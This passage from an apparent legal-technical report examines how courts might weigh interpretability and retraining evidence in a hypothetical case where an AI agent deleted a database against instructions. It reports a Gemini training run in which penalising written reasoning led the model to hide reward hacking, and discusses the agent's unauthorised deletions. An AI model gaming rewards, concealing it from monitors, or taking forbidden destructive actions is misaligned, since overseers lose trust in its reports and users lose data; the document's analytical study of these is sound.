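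This evidence is persuasive because the researchers predicted an odd and specific error before they found it, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. It doesn't prove causation, because very large datasets contain many errors, and the same pairs might also exist in the data of models without the fault. To show how much of the behaviour the pairs caused, a developer would have to retrain the model without them and count the wrong-language replies. Anthropic says in its summary that the method helped researchers find the data "that caused this", a stronger claim than the paper's, which is that the data corroborated their hypothesis. Anthropic also warns that some misaligned behaviour may not come from any specific data.

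### Google's penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. No faulty data was involved. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, which means scoring well without properly doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details.

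Over the run, the model mostly learned to leave hacking out of its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If hacking rose in line with its signs, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while acknowledged ones fell by only about a tenth.

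The evidence for the cause comes from a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is better causal evidence than a before-and-after change, which could have come from training in general. It is limited because the run was small, was not part of any production model, and had only one comparison run, which may have differed in other ways. Repeating both runs several times would show how much of the difference was due to chance.

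The records relevant to this fault are the grading code, the settings that determined what information the grader received, and the history of changes to both. A list of training files would not have helped to identify it. The firm in the deletion case should ask for the grading records too, because a grading rule, like a dataset, could explain the deletions. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If attempts that delete without asking score 0.9 on average and attempts that stop to ask score 0.7, deleting without asking will become more common even if no training example recommended it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, introduces a framework for measuring such pressures so that researchers can test which of them made a trait more common.

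### Ten retrainings in the deletion case

Suppose the court orders the developer to retrain the model ten times from a checkpoint saved just before the clean-up dataset came in. Five runs include the dataset. The other five replace it with the same amount of unrelated agent data, so that the two groups train for equally long. The experts replay the logged incident 1,000 times on each model, with these invented results:

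| | Deletion rate in each retrained model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With the dataset | 15, 16, 18, 19, 20 percent | 17.6 percent |
| Without the dataset | 4, 6, 7, 9, 11 percent | 7.4 percent |

The shipped model deleted the table in 18 percent of replays, well within the first group's range, so the retraining seems to have reproduced the original conditions.

Every model trained on the dataset did worse than every model trained without it. If the dataset had no effect, all 252 ways of dividing the ten results into two groups of five would be equally likely. Only one of them puts the five worst results in the group trained on the dataset, so the probability of this outcome would be about 0.4 percent. The group averages differ by 10.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 7 to 14.

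The experts should count this as ten results, not 10,000 replays. More replays would measure each model more precisely, but would not show how much the outcome varies between training runs. With a single retraining on each side, the difference could have been anywhere from 4 points (15 against 11) to 16 (20 against 4), so a party that pays for only one pair of runs learns fairly little from a favourable result.

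The table is strong evidence that the dataset contributed to the deletions, but weaker evidence that the firm would have kept its database without that dataset. The relative risk is 17.6 / 7.4, or about 2.4, which puts the probability of necessity at 0.58 or more. But the interval for the relative risk runs from about 1.6 to 3.5, which gives a range of 0.37 to 0.72 for that lower bound. A court that required a doubling of risk could accept the evidence because the estimate is above 2, or reject it because the interval includes values below 2. More retrainings would narrow the interval.

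The models trained without the dataset still deleted the table in 4 to 11 percent of replays, so something else in training contributes. The experts could look for the authorisation feature in both groups. If it is weaker in the models trained without the clean-up sessions, the training evidence and the evidence for the mechanism support each other.

If removing the data had made no difference, the result would have been harder to interpret. Copies of the same sessions might have remained in another dataset, or a second dataset might have been enough to produce the behaviour. Removing either source alone would then change nothing, even though together they caused the behaviour. A developer that offers such a result in its defence should show that it searched for copies and tried removing all the likely sources at once.

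### Whether using the data was a design fault

Proving the dataset's effect is not enough to prove a design defect, because the clean-up sessions also taught the model useful skills. Suppose models trained with the sessions complete 900 of 1,000 ordinary database jobs, and models trained without them complete 780. The developer could argue, with some justification, that leaving out the whole dataset would have made the product worse.

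A narrower change might be a better alternative. Suppose the user had prohibited deletions in 3,000 of the 40,000 sessions and the agent deleted records anyway. If a third set of models, retrained without those sessions, has an average deletion rate of 8 percent and completes 895 jobs in a thousand, the firm has a safer alternative design that requires a filter and completes five fewer jobs in a thousand. A jury would find it much harder to excuse the developer for omitting that filter than for using the dataset.

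The context of the examples matters as well as their content, as it did in the insecure-code experiments. The developer could have kept all the sessions and labelled the ones that broke an instruction as mistakes. Retraining could also test whether this would have worked.

The firm also needs evidence of what the developer could have known. A note from the developer's data team saying that some of the sessions ignored instructions would be valuable, as would a pre-release test result. If the cause was a subliminal trace in harmless-looking numbers, and the developer trained the model before anyone had published on the effect, negligence would be hard to prove.

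### When retraining is unaffordable

The ten retrainings were possible because the dataset was added late in training and the developer had kept a checkpoint from just before that point. If the suspected data had been in the first and most expensive stage, retraining could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a judge is unlikely to order that over a lost customer database. Cheaper tests exist, but each leaves a gap in the proof.

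| Substitute | What it can support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a smaller model of the same family | The data can cause this behaviour | The effect may differ at full size |
| Fine-tune a model that never saw the data on it | The data is enough to produce the behaviour | Late, concentrated training can have stronger effects |
| Train the shipped model to forget the data | The behaviour may depend on the data | Forgetting methods can suppress a behaviour whatever its source |
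| Calculate attribution scores | The data deserves testing | Scores often predict retraining poorly in large models |

Using several of these methods is better than relying on one, particularly if the experts write down their predictions first. They could calculate attribution scores for a small model and retrain it to check the scores before applying the same method to the shipped model. Without such a check, the scores would be estimates with no known error rate.

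A judge can also decide who bears the consequences of the missing test. *St. John* excused experts only from tests they could not run. Retraining may be impossible for the firm but only expensive for the developer, which owns the computers and the data. The judge could let the developer either run a smaller version of the experiment, at shared cost, or have the jury told that it declined. The case for making the developer pay is stronger if it deleted the checkpoint when it could already anticipate a lawsuit.

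The firm might also leave training out of its case. Its replays already support its claims that the model tends to fail and that a safer alternative model was possible, and few legal claims require proof of where a fault came from. Evidence about training is worth its cost mainly when the firm needs to show what the developer knew, or when its proposed safer alternative is a different choice of data or grading rule.

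## Defending the findings under the rules for expert evidence

Before a jury hears any of the findings in the invented deletion case, the developer will ask the judge to exclude them. The judge applies Rule 702 to each opinion separately, and may let an expert give one opinion and forbid the next. Suppose the firm's expert wants to tell the jury three things:

- The replay rate: starting from the logged state, the shipped model deleted the table in 180 of 1,000 runs, and a version the developer could have released deleted it in 45.
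- The feature claim: a feature for authorisation mediates the deletions, meaning that the situation in the log leads to deletions largely through that feature.
- The autoencoder's sentence: just before the command, a natural language autoencoder described the model's activations as "the user has approved removing these records". The expert presents this as what the model thought.

The rulings here are predictions based on the text of the rules and on decisions about other software. The table applies the five *Daubert* factors.

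| Factor | Replay rate | Feature claim | Autoencoder's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Anyone with the weights and the log can repeat it | Removing the feature tests its effect, but its label needs separate tests | Experts can check claims about the text, but have nothing to compare with a claimed belief |
| Peer review and publication | The statistics are standard | Many papers use the methods, mostly on other models and behaviours | The method is new, and the company that developed it published the main study |
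| Error rate | 18 percent, give or take 2.4 points for chance | Chance error is calculable, but nobody knows how often such labels are wrong | Unknown for a single sentence |
| Standards | A written replay protocol can supply them | Researchers have no common standard for stating assumptions | The expert would have to propose some |
| General acceptance | Strong | Researchers use the methods but disagree about what features are | Weak as proof of a belief |

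### What the jury would probably hear

The replay rate is the easiest finding to defend, because counting outcomes in repeated trials is ordinary statistics and the developer can run the same test. The most likely objection is that the expert lacked sufficient facts, for example because the log omitted a reply from the database. A judge would probably admit the figures as evidence of the model's tendency and of a safer alternative design. The expert should not say that the model deletes data in 18 percent of customers' jobs, because every replay began from the same unusual session.

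The feature claim combines a measurement with an interpretation. The measurement is that removing a certain pattern cut deletions to 60 in 1,000, while removing random patterns left them at 170. The interpretation is that the pattern represents authorisation, which depends on how the expert read the texts that activate it. A judge could admit the measurement but require the expert to call the pattern by a number, such as "feature 48,112", until separate tests support the "authorisation" label. The expert must also show that the feature was active in the logged session to connect it to the firm's loss. Skipping a feasible test is risky, as it was for the experts who found Toyota's "full-throttle bug".

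A judge would probably exclude the autoencoder's sentence if it were offered to prove what the model thought. Such descriptions can include made-up details, and jurors might treat the sentence as a confession. In the 2025 edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which federal judges consult but need not follow, Baker and Hobart warn that machines do not learn as people do. An expert who says the model "thought" something should therefore have to explain what measurable thing the word refers to.

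The expert could still use the sentence, because Rule 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably do so. The side offering the opinion may reveal that material to the jury only if its value in assessing the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. So the expert could use the sentence to decide which feature to test, then testify about the test. It would be better to change "approved" to "forbidden" in the description, apply the resulting difference to the model's activations, count the deletions again and give the jury that count.

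Some guidance comes from rulings on experts who relied on AI tools. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts amendments to the federal rules, collected several for its May meeting. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a damages expert used two commercial tools to value eight patents. He could not explain how one calculated its scores. He understood the other, but had given its inputs equal weight without giving a reason. The court excluded his testimony. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot and could not remember what he had typed. The New York judge gave Copilot the same prompt repeatedly and got a different figure each time.

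An expert in a federal case about a splitting maul, a tool for splitting wood, fared better. The expert had finished the report before asking ChatGPT to confirm its conclusions, and the judge saw "little risk" that using ChatGPT had affected the expert's method.

Given these cases, the firm's expert should save every description the autoencoder produces, with its settings, and disclose them all. If ten attempts on the same activation give ten different descriptions, the jury should not hear only the one about approval. The expert should also make sure the opinion would stand without that description.

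### An audit of causal claims

More replays cannot correct one weakness in the measurement behind the feature claim. An experiment can show that a change inside the model altered its behaviour without showing that the model normally works that way. That further conclusion depends on identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a result to support a particular causal claim. One is that removing a feature does not activate some other mechanism.

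In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating its identification assumptions. Six discussed some of these assumptions in passing and four did not. Five treated a measure of success, such as how much the behaviour changed, as if it established the cause, and another three partly did so. The remaining two were mainly about how such measures fail.

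Ten papers is a small sample. Lin and Liu chose them to cover several methods, and one person classified them. A follow-up with 30 papers and two coders also found no section on assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and details such as the year. Such a section would normally be in the body of a paper, so this result proves little. The coders also agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57 percent of the papers. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that the papers are unclear, but the coding rules may have been unclear instead. They acknowledge that neither sample can show how common the problem is.

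Their argument does not depend on the count, though, and a developer's lawyer could use it effectively in cross-examination. The firm's best response is to follow the five-part disclosure rule that Lin and Liu propose for research papers. In the deletion case, the expert's report might apply it like this:

| Requirement | Entry in the expert's report |
|---|---|
| State whether the claim is causal | Yes: in the logged state, this feature causes many of the deletions |
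| Name the strategy for identifying the cause | Removing the feature, compared with removing random features |
| List the assumptions, with reasons to believe them | Removal changes nothing else that matters and activates no mechanism that is normally idle |
| Test at least one, or show how sensitive the result is to it | Replace the feature's strength with its average instead of zero, and repeat with a second autoencoder |
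| Explain what follows if they fail | The replay rate stands, and the expert withdraws the claim about the mechanism |

Lin and Liu anticipate the objection that such lists will turn into boilerplate. That danger is real in journals but smaller in court, where the other side's lawyer can question the expert about each entry.

### The right effect by the wrong route

Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, provides the clearest example of a misleading experiment. Lin and Liu cite Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that patching a direction in a model's activations can change the model's behaviour as expected even when the behaviour does not depend on that direction.

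A toy model shows how. It has three activations, *u*, *v* and *w*, and its output is *v* + *w*.

| Run | *u* | *v* | *w* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text with the prohibition | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral text after the patch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Here only *w* carries the prohibition's effect to the output. *u* responds to the prohibition but does not affect the output, and *v* could affect the output but is 0 in both texts. Suppose an expert patches along the direction in which *u* and *v* rise equally. The two texts differ by (2, 0) in *u* and *v*, and the part of that difference along the chosen direction is (1, 1). Adding that part raises *v* to 1, which makes the output exactly what the prohibition would have produced. The patch scores a perfect effect of 1, although the model used neither *u* nor *v* to produce the original difference in output.

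The developer's expert could expose this by patching *u* and *v* separately. Patching *u* changes nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching *v* changes nothing because *v* has the same value in both texts. The expert could also point out that *v* never reaches 1 in ordinary text.

In 2024, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed how much this finding undermines interpretability methods. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covered some intuitive and desirable explanations, and they attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its patches. If they are right, an explanation can fail the test with separate patches without being wrong. The firm's expert should still run the test, because if only the developer's expert does, a judge will want to know why.

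### Unstable features and competing circuits

The authorisation feature also depends on which sparse autoencoder the experts trained. Leask and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. Lin and Liu report that about a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one. Leask's team also found that features from a larger autoencoder could break down into combinations of features from a smaller one.

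Lin and Liu conclude that researchers cannot justifiably attribute a behaviour to individual features if there is no single correct set of them. That goes a little too far for the deletion case. A feature that a large autoencoder finds may be real even if a smaller one misses it. The removal experiment also shows that a particular change to the activations reduced deletions, whatever the experts call the pattern they removed. But another autoencoder might split "authorisation" into "the user approved this" and "this is routine maintenance", which would support different explanations of why the model acted. The experts should therefore train several autoencoders, with different sizes and random starting points, and report how often a matching feature appears. If removing it cuts deletions to between 55 and 70 with four autoencoders out of five, that is much stronger evidence than a single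 result of 60.

Circuits, the sets of connected components that researchers propose as mechanisms, have a similar problem. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively, trained on simple logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could fit several algorithms. If two components each compute the answer, for example, a circuit containing either one reproduces the behaviour, and an expert who stops after finding one may call it the only mechanism.

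Méloux's team also discussed the looser view that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the behaviour. A court could often take that view. If the firm wants to prove only that the fault is in the model's weights, it need not show which of two circuits is responsible, because the developer supplied both. The choice between explanations matters when they imply different remedies. If one circuit fails to retain old instructions and another misclassifies routine clean-ups as approved, repeating the prohibition might fix the first fault but not the second. The expert would then need an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results before proposing either remedy as the safer alternative design.

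### What an error rate means

Suppose the firm's experts develop a detector that examines a model's activations for a tendency to lose track of old prohibitions. In tests on models with and without a planted version of this fault, the detector flags 90 percent of the faulty models and 5 percent of the sound ones. It then flags the developer's model. The chance that this model has the fault depends on those two rates and on how common the fault was to begin with, which statisticians call the prior, or base rate. The experts therefore can't give the chance as 90 or 95 percent from the test results alone.

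| Out of 1,000 models | Prior of 20 percent | Prior of 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the fault | 200 | 20 |
| Faulty models the detector flags | 180 | 18 |
| Sound models the detector flags | 40 | 49 |
| Share of flagged models that have the fault | 180 / 220, about 82 percent | 18 / 67, about 27 percent |

The same result from the same detector makes the claim more likely than not in one column and probably wrong in the other. So an expert who tells the jury the detector's accuracy without discussing the prior may badly mislead them. In the deletion case, the prior should be higher than for a model picked at random, because the replays already suggest a problem with old instructions. How much higher is a matter of judgment, so the expert should show the result for several priors instead of choosing one.

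A second test can help a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the probability is 27 percent after the first positive result, a positive result from a second test with the same error rates would raise it to about 87 percent. Running the same detector twice would not, because whatever caused a false positive the first time would probably cause another.

The error rates themselves may be wrong. If real faults are harder to recognise than planted ones, the detector might catch only 60 percent of them and wrongly flag 15 percent of sound models. With a prior of 20 percent, it would correctly flag 120 of 1,000 models and wrongly flag another 120, so a flagged model would be as likely to be sound as faulty.

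### Searching through 100,000 features

Interpretability experts usually test many hypotheses. A sparse autoencoder may have 100,000 features, and software can check them all for a link to the deletions. If each check has a 1 percent chance of a false positive, the search will produce about 1,000 false hits. If ten features really are involved and the search finds nine of them, fewer than one in a hundred hits will be genuine, and an expert could easily find a false one with a persuasive label.

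One correction is to require much stronger evidence for each feature. To keep the chance of even one false positive across the whole search below 5 percent, each feature has to pass a test that an irrelevant feature would pass only once in two million tries. Another correction is to retest the hits on fresh data. Of 1,000 spurious hits, about ten should pass a second test at the 1 percent level, and probably none would pass a third.

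Testing on fresh data removes only mistakes due to chance. A feature that tracks whether a database is a test database, not whether the deletion was authorised, could still pass every round, and the same confusion can mislead a probe. Picking the feature that cut deletions most in one set of replays also exaggerates its effect, because some of that reduction was probably due to chance. If the experts picked the authorisation feature because it scored best in the same 1,000 replays that they reported, the fall from 170 deletions to 60 is likely to be an overestimate, and they should report results from a new set of replays.

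### Precautions the experts can take

The firm's experts could prevent most of these attacks by agreeing on a procedure before they look at the logged session's activations:

1. Fix the hypothesis. They write down which feature should be active, what removing it should do to the number of deletions, and what result would prove them wrong. They send a hash of the document to a timestamping service.
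2. Hold data back. They use half of their example texts and replays to find the feature and label it, and report results only from the other half.
3. Test the method blind. A neutral engineer prepares 40 models, 20 with a planted fault and 20 that have had similar training without it. The experts have to sort them without knowing which are which.
4. Add demanding controls. Besides random features, they remove features that are equally active just before the command but concern something else, such as customer addresses.
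5. Let the other side repeat the work. They give the developer's experts the code, random seeds and autoencoders, and invite them to train autoencoders of their own.

The blind test deserves the most money because it produces an error rate that the experts can explain to a judge, but it has to include enough models. If the experts catch 18 of 20 faulty models and wrongly flag one of 20 sound ones, their detection and false-alarm rates match the 90 and 5 percent in the earlier example. But with only 20 sound models, one false alarm is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.1 to 25 percent. At 25 percent, a positive result would raise a prior probability of 20 percent that the model is faulty to only about 47 percent. The neutral engineer could use smaller models to make a bigger test affordable, though the developer would then argue that the results don't apply to its own model.

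Having the other side replicate the result is probably the most persuasive precaution. If the developer's experts repeat the removal and also get about 60 deletions, the developer's lawyer can dispute what the result means but can hardly call it unreliable.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs witnesses, so the firm could try to offer a printout of the autoencoder's sentence with a certificate of authenticity and no expert. Proposed Rule 707, in the text that the Advisory Committee published in August 2025, would close this possible gap by requiring machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to satisfy Rule 702(a) to (d). The rule would apply where the same evidence would fall under Rule 702 if it came from a witness, and would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments".

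Papers for the committee's meeting use *United States v. Gafford* (2025) to illustrate the concern. A woman had posted an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her own home and followed it to the defendant's address. She could not explain how it worked, but an appeals court accepted her test run as sufficient authentication. Other courts have been stricter. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, found 19 federal opinions from 2020 to April 2026 on authenticating evidence by showing that a process gives accurate results. In one, a Mississippi court refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. The firm's certificate for the agent's log should therefore explain how the logging system works and how someone checked its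 accuracy.

Under a draft note to the published rule, if nobody can explain how a process reached its result, the court should usually find that the offering party has not shown the process to be reliable. That party can overcome the problem with, for example, validation studies that show a low error rate. This is a sensible standard for interpretability tools, some of which are as hard to explain as the models they examine. A blind test would make a natural language autoencoder more credible than a description of its design would.

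The committee's papers count 59 comments on the rule. Three supported it as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The objections pulled in different directions:

- Many people thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and "simple scientific instruments" too vague.
- Some feared the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI output without an expert. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, called this a misconception, since the rule would make such evidence harder to admit.
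- A witness statement for the January hearing argued that requirements written for human experts fit machines badly. Capra answered that it makes no sense to apply one standard when an expert relies on AI and another when nobody testifies.
- The association of federal magistrate judges wanted to see what problems arose before anyone wrote a rule.
- One lawyer argued that courts can already use the authentication rules to make sure machine output is reliable. Capra answered that those rules set a lower standard of proof.

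On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It revised the text and planned more study, according to Furman (2026) in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence, keeps the four requirements of Rule 702 and adds a duty to notify the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a court accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". It defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Lawyers could dispute whether a description of a model's activations is a prediction, recommendation or decision.

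The committee would have to publish the new text for comment again, so it could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest, according to the *Texas Law Review* essay. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the wait may show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, reported that the committee was also considering a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and organising a symposium. The committee scheduled its autumn meeting for 15 October in Boston (PRIA, *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*). The symposium that month was to consider whether a rule was necessary at all (LCJ, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck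 In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

The delay should make little difference to the firm if it calls an expert, because Rule 702 already applies. Rule 707 would not cover the deletion command in the log, because the command is the act in dispute, not an opinion. It might cover a confession that the agent wrote afterwards. A human witness would need expert knowledge to explain why the software failed, so a court could hold the agent's explanation to the same standard if the firm offered it without an expert.

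### How the developer can use the same methods

The developer's experts must also satisfy Rule 702, and they can use the same techniques. They might recompute the activations for the logged session and show that the authorisation feature was inactive. They might find a second circuit that explains the deletions equally well, or replay the incident with the supplier's agent software changed and show that the deletions stop. An autoencoder might produce a sentence that helps the developer, such as "the tool says this table is a backup". A judge who excludes the firm's sentence about approval should exclude this one too.

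A negative result can be strong evidence. With the detector described earlier and a prior of 20 percent, 20 of every 1,000 models would be faulty but pass the test, and 760 would be sound and pass it. A model that passed would therefore have about a 2.6 percent chance of being faulty. But the developer would have to show that the detector catches 90 percent of faults like the alleged one. Failing to find an authorisation feature in one sparse autoencoder is much weaker evidence, because the autoencoder may have missed features that the model has.

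The developer can also run any number of experiments on its own model and present the most favourable, an advantage the jury may not notice. Federal procedure requires an expert who prepares a report for trial to disclose the facts or data behind the opinions, but it largely protects the work of consultants who do not testify. A developer could have a consultant try 20 versions of the replay, then give its trial expert only the version with the fewest deletions. The firm could do the same with its own consultants once it had access to the model. To prevent this, the judge could make access to the weights conditional on a shared register, in which both sides enter every experiment, including those by consultants, before they run it and add the result afterwards.
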